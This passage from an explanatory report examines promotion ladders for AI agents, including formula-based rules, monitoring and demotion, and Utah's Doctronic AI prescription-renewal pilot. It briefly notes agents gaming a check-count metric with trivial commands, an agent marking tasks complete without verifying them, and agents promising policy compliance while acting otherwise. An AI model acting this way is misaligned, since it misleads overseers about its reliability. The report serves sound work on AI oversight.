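The third and fourth stages resemble ExxonMobil's ceiling, except that an outside board would set it, so a hospital short of staff couldn't raise it. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for an AI with a restricted license, and liability would move to the developer as the AI gained autonomy in lower-risk work. That would give developers a reason not to push for promotion too early.

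In the editorial *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal a clever thought experiment but think it would be hard to define who is responsible and to find regulators with enough expertise. The proposed stages also don't specify how many cases a residency should last or how many mistakes would end it.

Utah officials have used similar language in *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board. The slides list four "long-term regulatory hypotheses", one of which is modeled on physician licensing. Under that one, federal regulators would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the state's licensing division would enforce the rules afterwards. The other three are AI working under a physician's oversight, structured clinical trials, and monitoring throughout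 a model's life. The officials asked the board to help evaluate all four, so the residency is only an idea for now. It is separate from the state's current pilot of AI prescription renewals.

Medical educators have also adapted entrustment for their own AI tools. *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, by Gin, O'Sullivan, ten Cate and colleagues, proposes judging a tool's ability, integrity and benevolence for a particular task. It does not list humility as a separate criterion, but a tool that can't detect when a task is beyond it needs more supervision than its ability suggests.

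*Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI tasks into six levels by how much harm an unreviewed error would do. Formatting a document is near the bottom, and helping a committee identify struggling students is at the top. Unreviewed decisions about admissions or grades are not permitted at any level. Because the levels rank tasks, an AI can't move up by doing lower-level work well, since formatting ten thousand documents correctly is no evidence that it can judge students.

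### Where the comparison with trainees breaks down

A trainee is still the same person a few days after being promoted, but an agent may be running on a different model by then. Patil and colleagues point out that an update can make an agent worse without warning. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello of Stanford raises a related concern that once an organization has accepted a tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it first received. Under Bressman's yearly retest, patients could be exposed to a worsened agent for up to a year if nothing else triggered a new test.

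Errors also spread differently when one model does the work of many doctors. Suppose 1,000 patients a year have a rare drug interaction that 5% of doctors don't know about. About 50 of those patients will see a doctor who misses it. If one model treats all 1,000 and has the same gap, it may miss every case, and a second copy checking its work would probably miss them too. But a single correction can fix every copy, and a model that detects the interaction may protect the 50 patients whose doctors would have missed it. Promoting a widely used model is therefore closer to changing a national treatment guideline than to promoting one doctor.

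Some of the honesty and caution that supervisors look for in trainees depends on personal consequences: a trainee who lies about a test result can lose a career. A model has no license of its own, and if it had one, revoking it would hurt only the company that sells the model. The company therefore has to get the same behavior from an agent through training, testing and technical limits, and has to name a person who answers for the results.

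Hospitals also promote trainees so that they learn to take responsibility while a supervisor can still help. A doctor who doesn't learn this during training has to learn it later without a supervisor, which is riskier. This reason doesn't apply to agents. Promoting an agent early saves a company time and money, but the agent doesn't become more competent by working alone. Trainees also learn from corrections, whereas an agent usually repeats a mistake until someone changes its instructions or its model.

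An agent needs far more tests than a trainee, but it has the advantage that a company can test it thousands of times. A student who has done a measurement correctly five times could, on those numbers alone, still have an error rate as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. Supervisors accept five because they know enough about people to expect that someone who has passed medical school and measured five patients' blood pressure correctly will almost certainly manage the sixth. Language models are less predictable, and may handle a difficult case well but fail on an easy one with slightly different wording. If an agent made no dangerous errors in 3,000 representative cases, its true rate of such errors would probably be below 0.1%.

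Someone still has to grade the results. In the gastroscopy formula, grading a very large number of cases removes the 43% of score variance that comes from differences between cases, but leaves the 26% that comes from assessors. If graders disagreed as much when comparing several agents, reliability with one grader could not exceed 0.54, however many outputs they marked. With three graders, the limit would be 0.78.

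## The Digital Apprentice: a promotion rule written as a formula

*The Digital Apprentice*, which Travis Weber and Rohit Taneja of the company Pheo published in June 2026, writes the decision to promote an agent as a formula. This goes further than ExxonMobil's levels, which have no numbers attached, and the medical guide by ten Cate and colleagues, whose numbers have little evidence behind them. The formula is precise enough to check with arithmetic, and with plausible settings it would often hold back excellent agents and sometimes promote poor ones.

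### The tiers and the conditions

Each skill has its own tier. An agent starts by only observing people at work. After a set number of sessions, it moves to the lowest working tier if a person authorizes the move.

| Tier | What the agent may do | What the person does | Closest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 Sandbox | Write isolated drafts | Reviews every output before it takes effect | Drafting step |
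| L1 Draft | Produce outputs that are on their way to execution | Approves each output before it has outside effects | Approval step |
| L2 Autonomous | Use the skill independently under monitoring | Steps in only for exceptions | Acting alone |

Despite its name, the Draft tier is closer to the approval step than to the drafting step.

Promotion depends on the correction rate over a window, which is a set number of consecutive outputs of one skill:

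correction rate = outputs that a person corrected / outputs in the window

An agent can move up a tier when it meets these conditions:

1. Net improvement: the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
2. Low correction: the rate is at or below a fixed limit.
3. Quality score: a set share of the outputs in the window reach a minimum score. This applies only if the company has a validated automatic scorer.

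A person must also authorize the promotion, and the system records who did. The agent cannot promote itself.

The three-window gap is the only number in the rule. Weber and Taneja leave the window length, the correction limit and the minimum score to the company. With windows of 50 outputs, an agent could be promoted after 200 outputs at the earliest, because the comparison needs four windows.

The paper's pilot tested the quality scoring but not the promotion rule. Nobody counted human corrections, and no skill moved up or down a tier. A Qwen model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each comparison, and a Gemma model scored the answers on six qualities. The average score was 0.717 with plain retrieval from a professional's documents, and 0.957 after the system had turned those documents into guidance on method and style. On prompts about a new topic, the average fell only to 0.930, but the score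 for giving a clear next step was 0.770. A company that used only the average as its third condition could miss a serious weakness.

### Which agents would pass

Suppose a company uses windows of 50 outputs and a correction limit of 5%, which allows at most two corrections per window. The table shows an agent's chance of passing any one window, assuming its long-run correction rate is steady and the outputs are independent.

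| Long-run correction rate | Meets the 5% limit | Meets the limit and has improved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1% | 99% | 27% |
| 2% | 92% | 34% |
| 5% | 54% | 34% |
| 10% | 11% | 10% |

An agent that never needs a correction can never be promoted, because its correction rate cannot fall below zero. An agent with a 1% rate is less likely to pass than one with a 5% rate, since it has less room to improve. The condition also adds almost no protection against promoting the 10% agent. That agent meets the limit only in an unusually lucky window, and its rate in such a window is nearly always lower than it was three windows before.

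Accepting a tie would mostly fix this. The perfect agent would then always pass, and the 1% agent would pass 73% of the time instead of 27%.

Repeated checks also make a mistaken promotion more likely. The 10% agent meets the 5% limit in about 11% of windows, but the chance that it does so in at least one of ten windows is about 69%. Those ten windows contain 500 outputs, and the chance that a 10% agent has 25 or fewer corrections in 500 is below one in a thousand. Judging all the recent windows together is therefore much safer than waiting for a good one. The person who authorizes the promotion could do this only if the company shows them the whole record.

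A tired reviewer can also help an agent meet both correction conditions, because missed errors lower the correction rate and make the agent seem to improve. Weber and Taneja acknowledge the danger of complacency and recommend periodically seeding errors, but their formula doesn't include the share of errors the reviewer catches. A company could add a minimum catch rate as another condition.

### How many clean cases are enough

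A limit of 5% may be fine for clumsy wording, but not for payments to the wrong person. A company would normally require a record with no dangerous errors, and a longer record is stronger evidence.

If an agent's true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean record can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

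(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug researchers use it to plan safety studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* calculated that if none of 1,250 patients had a liver problem after taking the painkiller, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000.

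| Cases with no recorded error | Highest plausible error rate | If reviewers catch only one error in three |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.72% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The smallest of these numbers, 250, is also a patient threshold in Utah's contract for prescription renewals. An agent with 250 clean cases could still make up to 120 dangerous errors in its next 10,000 cases.

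The middle column assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only a fraction *c* of errors, each case produces a recorded error with probability c × p, so the limit rises to 3/(c × n). *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives similar advice for drug trials, where a report of no side effects means little unless the researchers looked for them thoroughly.

The cases also have to be independent and typical of the later work. If 3,000 refunds are really 300 different situations repeated ten times each, the evidence may be closer to 300 cases, with a limit of 1%. The agent must also stay the same, because a clean record applies to the version that produced it.

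A record with one dangerous error is still useful. The error raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so one error in 1,250 cases means the true rate is probably below 0.38%. The company should find out why the error happened before relying on that figure.

When some failures are acceptable, a test can also be inconclusive. *AgentAssay* (2026) has three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. In its example, an agent needs a pass rate of 85%, but after 50 trials the plausible range for its true rate still extends down to 78.9%, so the verdict is inconclusive. The Digital Apprentice formula has no such verdict, so 50 lucky outputs would be enough for promotion.

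### Counting consecutive approvals

Three months after the first paper, *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) took a different approach. Its software controls the commands an agent runs on a computer and promotes the agent for one kind of action on one resource after a number of consecutive approvals. A rejection resets the count to zero.

The Digital Apprentice calculates the number of clean approvals required for promotion from the failure rate that the company can tolerate. At 95% confidence, a company that tolerates a 10% failure rate needs 29 clean approvals, one that tolerates 5% needs 59, and one that tolerates 2% needs 149. The paper suggests the 10% level for writing documentation and the 2% level for changing business logic. For 13 of its 33 kinds of action, including deleting data and reading credentials, no number of approvals is enough.

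"The Digital Apprentice" acknowledges that its product still uses a threshold of ten approvals for every kind of action that can be promoted. Ten clean approvals can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%.

The resets make promotion slow. With a requirement of 59, an agent that fails 5% of the time needs 392 approvals on average to get a clean run. Taneja and Weber present this as the drawback of the rule, but it is also how long the rule takes to promote an agent right at the limit. By the same formula, an agent that fails 1% of the time needs about 81 approvals, and one that fails 10% of the time needs about 5,000. The rule therefore strongly favors good agents, but any agent will eventually pass if the company keeps counting. The 95% confidence applies to 59 cases chosen in advance, not to the first clean run of 59 in a long record.

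*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a method that avoids this problem. It estimates the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind of failure, and updates an upper limit on that chance as testing continues. The limit remains valid however often the tester checks it, so testing can stop as soon as the limit is low enough. The method still assumes test cases are independent and come from the same mix of work.

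Companies also need to test a threshold on different cases from the ones they used to set it. In *READY or Not* (2026), researchers used one set of cases to choose a threshold for which cases an agent should handle alone, then fixed it and measured the agent's success on a separate set of 375. If they had used the same cases for both, the measured success would have been partly luck, because the threshold had been chosen to fit those cases.

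Even a sound limit applies only to the risk of a single action, and that risk adds up over many actions. Taneja and Weber calculate that at a failure rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions would contain five failures on average. The risk of a wrong promotion also grows with the number of promotion decisions. If a company tested 100 agents whose failure rates were all just over their limits, it would wrongly promote about five of them.

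Taneja and Weber also acknowledge they know of no way to estimate the unsupervised failure rate from approvals alone. A company would still need a shadow run or a separately graded random sample.

### Automatic demotion

Under the Digital Apprentice rule, a person must authorize a promotion, but the software automatically demotes a skill when its correction rate rises above a limit or the inputs become too unfamiliar. The agent then has to meet the promotion conditions again and get a new authorization.

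This asymmetry is sensible because an undeserved demotion usually adds some review time, while a late demotion can harm customers. Suppose a company demotes an agent after three or more corrections in a window of 20. An agent with a steady 2% correction rate would have about a 50% chance of an undeserved demotion over 100 windows. Many companies would accept that risk for riskier work.

The correction-rate trigger is less reliable at the top tier because people step in only for exceptions. If 8% of refunds are wrong but people notice only one error in ten, the recorded correction rate is 0.8%. The rate would drop on the day of the promotion, when the company needs it to detect trouble.

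A company can avoid this by checking a random sample of the agent's work. But if it checks one refund in ten, a window of 50 checked refunds takes 500 refunds to fill. At a 10% error rate, about 50 wrong refunds would go out in that time. A volume cap would slow these losses, and the unfamiliar-input trigger could act sooner because it does not depend on a reviewer.

Corrections can rise even if the agent hasn't got worse. Weber and Taneja point out that the professional may have changed their method, or the company may have changed its scoring criteria. It is still reasonable to demote the agent first and investigate afterwards, but retraining it would be a mistake if the company had only changed its refund policy.

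The improvement condition can also make it easier for an agent that has just recovered to regain its tier than for a consistently good agent to earn it. After a bad spell, the comparison window is full of corrections, so almost any normal window counts as an improvement.

### What a model update does to the record

A clean record does not carry over to a new model, because even a model that is better overall fails on some cases its predecessor handled.

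Sheng and Lu (2026) call these failures negative flips in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They compared old and new versions of small open models on several sets of problems. On one set of programming tasks, the old versions had solved 121 to 296 problems, and each update broke 17 to 40 of them. They tried to predict which answers would break, but no single signal worked best across all tasks and updates.

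Upgrades between more recent models can change results less. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports a regression rate of 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash when they judged search results with one prompt. A second prompt produced much higher rates in nearly all model families. A company therefore has to test the new model with its own prompts, since another company's results may not apply.

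Asking the new agent whether it will follow the rules does not help much. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same instructions and memories of resisting pressure to break rules. In 5,760 runs, they asked each agent about its commitment to policy, presented a decision from one of 12 regulated fields, and then pushed back on its choice. All three models promised to comply, but some swaps between models changed how often the agent actually complied, while others made no measurable difference.

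The company may not know that anything has changed. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change by the provider, although models also vary from run to run. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) handles this variation by running each test case several times and counting it as passed only if every run succeeds. An agent that succeeds on a case 95% of the time would pass five runs in a row only 77% of the time.

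*Recursive Governance* (2026) has the strictest rule for model updates. The agent is suspended as soon as the provider releases a new version and reinstated only after a new validation. If the provider allows it, a company could instead keep the old model running while it tests the new one.

Testing the new version can take less time than building the original record, because the company can rerun stored cases. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* compares the two versions case by case and uses McNemar's test, which checks whether one version is right significantly more often in the cases where they differ. Suppose the new version fixes 12 of 500 cases and breaks 12 others. The pass rate is unchanged and the test finds no significant difference, but 12 customers who used to get the right answer would now get a wrong one. Someone should read those cases before the company promotes the new version.

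*RADE* (2026) recommends using both a permanent set of test cases and a fresh set. The permanent set shows whether old problems have returned. It usually contains many past failures, so it isn't a typical sample of the work, and the 3/n formula doesn't apply to a clean result on it. The fresh set is better for estimating the new agent's error rate. *RADE* also measures how often the new version chooses a different type of outcome, such as paying a refund instead of passing the request to a person. This finds changes worth inspecting, but it would miss a $400 refund paid in place of a $40 one.

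### Soei: promotion based on completed checks

Khan and Kumar K S (2026), both at Intel, propose in *Soei* a promotion system for coding agents that relies less on a reviewer's corrections. Their software records whether the agent checked its work after its last edit, for example by running the changed program. They tested the recording on 45 sessions from one developer.

| Level | What the agent may do | Main evidence required |
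|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | None |
| L1 | Edit files with approval | An accurate record of which edits succeeded, and a report of unchecked work |
| L2 | Edit and hand back work without approval of each step | Every claim of completion is verified or flagged, few sessions end unchecked, and no credentials leak |
| L3 | Run several sessions and sub-agents that build on each other | Traceable handoffs, and at least 95% of completion claims verified |
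| L4 | Merge and deploy code within a policy | Signed records of origin, tests against known answers, and automatic demotion if results worsen |

The agent in the study was far from the L3 target. It marked 322 tasks as complete after editing files, but checked only 136 of them (42%) between the edit and marking them complete. Khan and Kumar K S estimate that the agent did no check after its last edit in 23.4% of the exchanges in which it edited code (plausible range 17.1% to 35.7%).

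A tired reviewer can't improve these figures by approving bad work. However, the prototype records only that a check ran, not whether it passed, so a failed test counts as much as a successful one. So does a quick check that a file loads. Formal tests made up 4.5% of the checks. An agent that learned to run a trivial command after every edit could reach the target without writing better code, and Vaid's experiments suggest that some models would do something similar. The first improvement Khan and Kumar K S list is recording the results of checks.

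The figures also depend on what counts as a check. With the first version of their classifier, the share of unchecked exchanges was 42.1%, but after they taught it to recognize other kinds of checks, the share fell to 25.1% for the same sessions. Under a rule like the Digital Apprentice's, a company that upgraded its classifier this way could mistake the change for an improvement in the agent.

Soei would demote an agent automatically if a model update made its results worse. The targets are proposals. The study did not promote or demote any agent, so it can't show whether 95% is high enough.

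### Evidence that stops applying

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) separates whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to the current situation. A test of a trading agent in a calm market is still a valid record after the market crashes, but it may not justify letting the agent trade in the crash. A change in inputs can also trigger demotion in the Digital Apprentice, but Shajari links each permission to the specific evidence that supports it.

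The company first sets a ceiling on the agent's authority. The software then works out how much of that authority the applicable evidence supports under the company's policy. If the model is replaced, tests of the old model may no longer apply, and the agent loses the permissions that depended on them. A cosmetic change, such as a new color theme for a dashboard, doesn't affect the agent's permissions.

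Shajari tested this with a simulated broker. In normal conditions, the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000 alone, under a ceiling of $30,000. When the market entered a state that the tests had not covered, the software cut the cap to $1,000, stopped live trading and allowed the agent only to propose orders. It restored the earlier permissions when the market returned to normal. With the same evidence but a more tolerant policy, the software kept live trading on with a $5,000 cap, so an agent's authority depends on the policy as well as the evidence.

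After the agent's authority was cut, the software also rejected an order that it had authorized earlier but not yet sent. Without this check, the agent's old orders could still go out after it lost permission.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, use a similar ceiling. Good performance can unlock authority below the ceiling, but only a new grant from the user can raise it, because an agent often produces part of its own record, such as test results and task histories, and so could influence the evidence for its promotion. They also treat a change of task, such as moving from testing code to deploying it, as a reason to review the permission even if the agent hasn't changed.

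Shajari's experiments show that the software follows its rules in prepared scenarios, but not that $1,000 was the right cap or that the cuts would prevent losses in a real market. Shajari describes gradual promotion as part of the design but did not test it. The system responds only to changes it detects, so the agent would keep its $10,000 cap if a provider altered a model without announcing it and no monitor detected the change.

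## Prescription renewals in Utah: a ladder written into a contract

Utah has written a permission ladder into a contract. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI from Doctronic, a health technology company. A doctor approves each renewal at first, but the contract reduces that review as the AI handles more patients. The contract sets the number of patients for each of the early stages, but not how well the AI must perform before the next stage begins.

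### What the state waived

US law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily suspend particular state rules for one company and study the results. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the final contract, despite its title. The office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed it in October 2025.

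Under the contract, the division takes no action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, as long as the AI only renews prescriptions and the company follows its safety plan. The division also won't discipline a doctor for being the named prescriber on these renewals, provided the doctor does nothing else in the case and doesn't deal with the patient directly. If the AI reaches the later stages, it could therefore issue a prescription under the name of a doctor who has not seen the case.

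Patients can still sue Doctronic if the AI harms them. Federal law still applies, because a state can waive only its own rules, as the law professor Sara Gerke points out in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It is unclear whether the AI needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration as a medical device. Doctronic's executives consider the AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the agency for permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

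### What the AI may renew

The contract lists 192 drugs, many of them for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI may renew one of these for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed it. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of refills, which the contract doesn't specify.

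A request goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification service and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks Surescripts, a national database of dispensed drugs, for a more recent prescription.
3. The AI asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and lab tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.
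5. The pharmacy receives the prescription with a label showing that it came from an AI.

The AI must pass a case to a doctor if the case is complex, if the patient may have a complication from the drug, or if the information conflicts, such as when Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to one of Doctronic's doctors. Once doctors stop reviewing renewals in advance, the pharmacist will be the only professional who sees a renewal before the patient takes the drug. The contract doesn't require Doctronic to show the pharmacist what the patient told the AI.

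### Three phases without a pass mark

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review | Closest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal | Approval step |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | Acting alone, with every case checked |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Acting alone, with a sample checked |

In phase three, doctors also analyze the escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system once a year.

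The gradual reduction after phase one is sensible. A doctor who finds a mistake in phase two can still call the patient, who may have most of a 90-day supply left. But the contract sets no deadline for the later review and no cap on renewals per day. Doctronic says tens of thousands of people use its existing service every day, so if Utah patients surged, the AI could get through much of phase two before doctors had caught up on their reviews.

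The contract names benchmarks for each phase. In phase one, they are the share of requests the AI approves, the share of its decisions that doctors agree with, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical failure. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. None of these benchmarks has a pass mark, so as written, phase two begins with the 251st patient regardless of how often doctors agreed with the AI's decisions.

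Officials can still stop a promotion. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that the AI must show "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two begins, but doesn't define the term. The office can also end the contract at any time and for any reason. But there is no rule for demotion, so no error rate would automatically return the AI to an earlier phase. The count also doesn't restart when Doctronic changes the model, although regular updates are expected under the contract.

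Even a perfect record in phase one would provide little evidence about any one drug, because the 250 patients could be taking any of 192 drugs. If 4% of them took a blood thinner, doctors would review only ten such patients before the AI started renewing blood thinners on its own.

The contract's 250 is the total number of patients for all drugs, with no separate requirement for each drug class. Some press accounts describe a stricter rule. According to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each class before the AI can act alone in that class. The drug list has nine classes, so that rule would require 2,250 reviewed renewals, including 250 for blood thinners and related drugs. It would have been a better rule, because a good record with allergy tablets is weak evidence that the AI can handle blood thinners.

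Sources also conflict on phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, based on interviews with the company in August 2026, reports that Doctronic will check a 10% sample of cases in that phase. The contract requires doctors to review every case in phase two and allows sampling only in phase three. The state's April letter also describes clinician review soon after the AI issues a prescription. The contract's rule applies unless the office's director has amended the safety plan in writing. If 10 of 1,000 renewals were dangerous, a 10% sample would have about a one in three chance of including none of them.

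### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. The table converts the data sheet's percentages into cases per 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Cases per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommends renewal (72%)** | **720** |
| First doctor agrees (91% of these) | 655 |
| First doctor wants more information, but a second approves | 43 |
| Neither doctor approves | 22 |
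| **AI passes the case to a doctor (28%)** | **280** |
| Doctor agrees that this was appropriate (69% of these) | 193 |
| Doctor considers it overly cautious | 87 |

The real number of cases is harder to find. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives a count. Phase one is supposed to cover 250 patients and had not ended, so the sample was probably no more than a few hundred requests. If the AI recommended 180 renewals, which is 72% of 250, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 86% and 94%. With 50 recommendations, it could be between 80% and 96%.

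The data sheet also reports that at least one of two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. This figure can't be lower than the 91%, because the second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had asked for more information, such as a lab result. The second doctor might have objected to some of the renewals the first had approved, but didn't review them.

According to the published percentages, the second doctor approved about 6% of all recommended renewals after the first had hesitated. If the two were equally strict, the second would also have hesitated over about 6% that the first had approved, leaving roughly 85% approved by both. The approval rate for the same recommendations could therefore be 97% if either doctor's approval is enough, 91% if only one doctor reviews them, or 85% if both must approve.

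On the same assumption, two doctors would agree with each other about 88% of the time, close to the first doctor's 91% agreement with the AI. This fits what the State of Utah told the medical board in its slides, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The AI also did better than approving every request would have. If doctors would have renewed the prescriptions in the cases they called overly cautious, they considered about 74% of all requests suitable for renewal, so approving every request would have matched their judgment about 74% of the time.

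The reviewers worked for Doctronic, which benefits from a good result. They also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI didn't ask about dizziness, or the patient misunderstood a question, the record could still look complete and the renewal reasonable. The contract calls for reviewers to check the accuracy of the medication history, but they can't do that from the AI's notes alone. Most of the doctors in Biro's simulation missed errors of this kind even though they had the patient's message in front of them. The published results don't measure how many errors Doctronic's reviewers catch.

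About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said the office had received no reports of a serious safety incident. Where Doctronic's doctors and AI disagreed, the company rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. These are good signs, but only for the AI and doctors working together. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

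Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, since doctors considered 31% of the escalations too cautious. The state welcomed the caution and saw no urgency in reducing it. Tuning would help patients who now wait for a doctor unnecessarily, but the 91% figure would apply to an older, more cautious version of the AI.

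### The medical board's demand for suspension

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On April 20, 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because otherwise someone could stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

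State officials refused the next day. They said the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor approved every refill in phase one, and that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They invited the board to look at the data with them. Their answer is reasonable for phase one, but the board was mainly worried about renewals without a doctor, which phases two and three would allow.

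The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed that worry in May in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The memo draws comparisons with current practice, in which doctors often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's records alone. The memo acknowledges that these comparisons have limits, because a pharmacist talks to the patient and may know them, and because missing information matters most in long-term treatment.

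The memo also argues that the pilot can improve access to care. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment, and researchers have linked about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medication as prescribed. Most of the gain in access probably comes in phase one, though, because patients can already skip the office visit. Phase two would mainly save doctors' time and remove any delay caused by their review. Access is therefore a stronger reason to run the pilot than to move quickly to phase two. At three months, the office had only anecdotal evidence of benefits, such as round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

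Michelle Mello of Stanford had raised different concerns in March. In the summary of her article *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she writes that the evidence from before the launch was limited and that she sees no plan for independent evaluation. She also points out that an expiring prescription gives doctors a reason to see a patient and check for other problems, and that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability.

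Her concern about the earlier evidence seems fair. Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's statement that its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time. The figure in the company's proposal comes from its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its top diagnosis agreed in 81%. Choosing a treatment for a sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug for another 90 days, so the study provides little evidence about renewals.

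Other groups objected to the reduction in review. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

### What the state changed

The state has since published results and started an independent evaluation, which answers part of Mello's criticism. Officials and the medical board have set up a joint working group. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* now includes outside reviewers with clinical experience and members of relevant boards.

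The May memo recommended further changes to the pilot, including one about medical records. Surescripts can show that a patient has been taking an antidepressant for two years, but not that another clinic diagnosed bipolar disorder last month, which could make the drug a poor choice. The office considered requiring Doctronic to get the patient's full record or arrange a free video visit. It decided that Doctronic should recommend both options but let patients decline, because a requirement could exclude people with no regular doctor.

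The office also recommended different rules for some of the riskier drugs:

- **Flecainide**, which treats irregular heartbeats: remove it from the list, along with similar drugs.
- **Three drugs that prevent blood clots** (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel): ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures before every refill, and send any "yes" to a doctor. Limit the initial supply to 30 days, then require a doctor's visit at about day 90, reviews twice a year and current lab results.
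- **Steroids such as prednisone**: never renew short courses automatically. For long-term prednisone, require a visit at day 60 and every quarter afterwards.
- **Chlorthalidone**, a blood pressure drug: require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at day 90.

These rules come closer to granting permission for each kind of action, instead of giving the AI more autonomy over all 192 drugs at once. They also weaken the memo's argument for a flexible rule on medical records. The office reasoned that the list already excluded the drugs for which a full record would matter most, yet it wanted lab results for several drugs still on the list.

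The memo's last recommendations concern liability. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office recommended deleting the disclaimer and lifting the cap for AI renewals. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, but courts have not yet decided who is responsible for errors made by AI, as Mello notes in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

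In its slides for the board, the state lists improvements to the pilot that include updated liability terms, better access to records, the removal of one drug, presumably flecainide, and outside validation of the data Doctronic reports. The validation should make the pilot less dependent on company reviewers if outside doctors judge the cases themselves, but it would help less if they only check that Doctronic added up its own doctors' answers correctly.

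### The pilot's status in December 2026

According to the most recent public accounts, the pilot is in phase one. Doctronic told the Associated Press in July that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but doctors were still reviewing every refill in August, when Fierce Healthcare described the program. Neither Utah nor Doctronic appears to have announced the start of phase two since then.

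The contract's initial twelve-month term began with the last signature on October 24, 2025, and ended in late October 2026, less than ten months after the launch. Doctronic could request one extension of up to a year. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on October 9, but there seems to be no public announcement of an extension. If the state granted one, the pilot is probably still in phase one. If it did not, the division's promise not to enforce the licensing rules has expired.

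It is also unclear whether the count of 250 has held the pilot back. Doctronic may not have reached 250 patients in Utah, or officials may have kept it in phase one longer because they wanted better evidence. In the second case, the state would have been applying its own unpublished standard.

### Legion Health and Nolla

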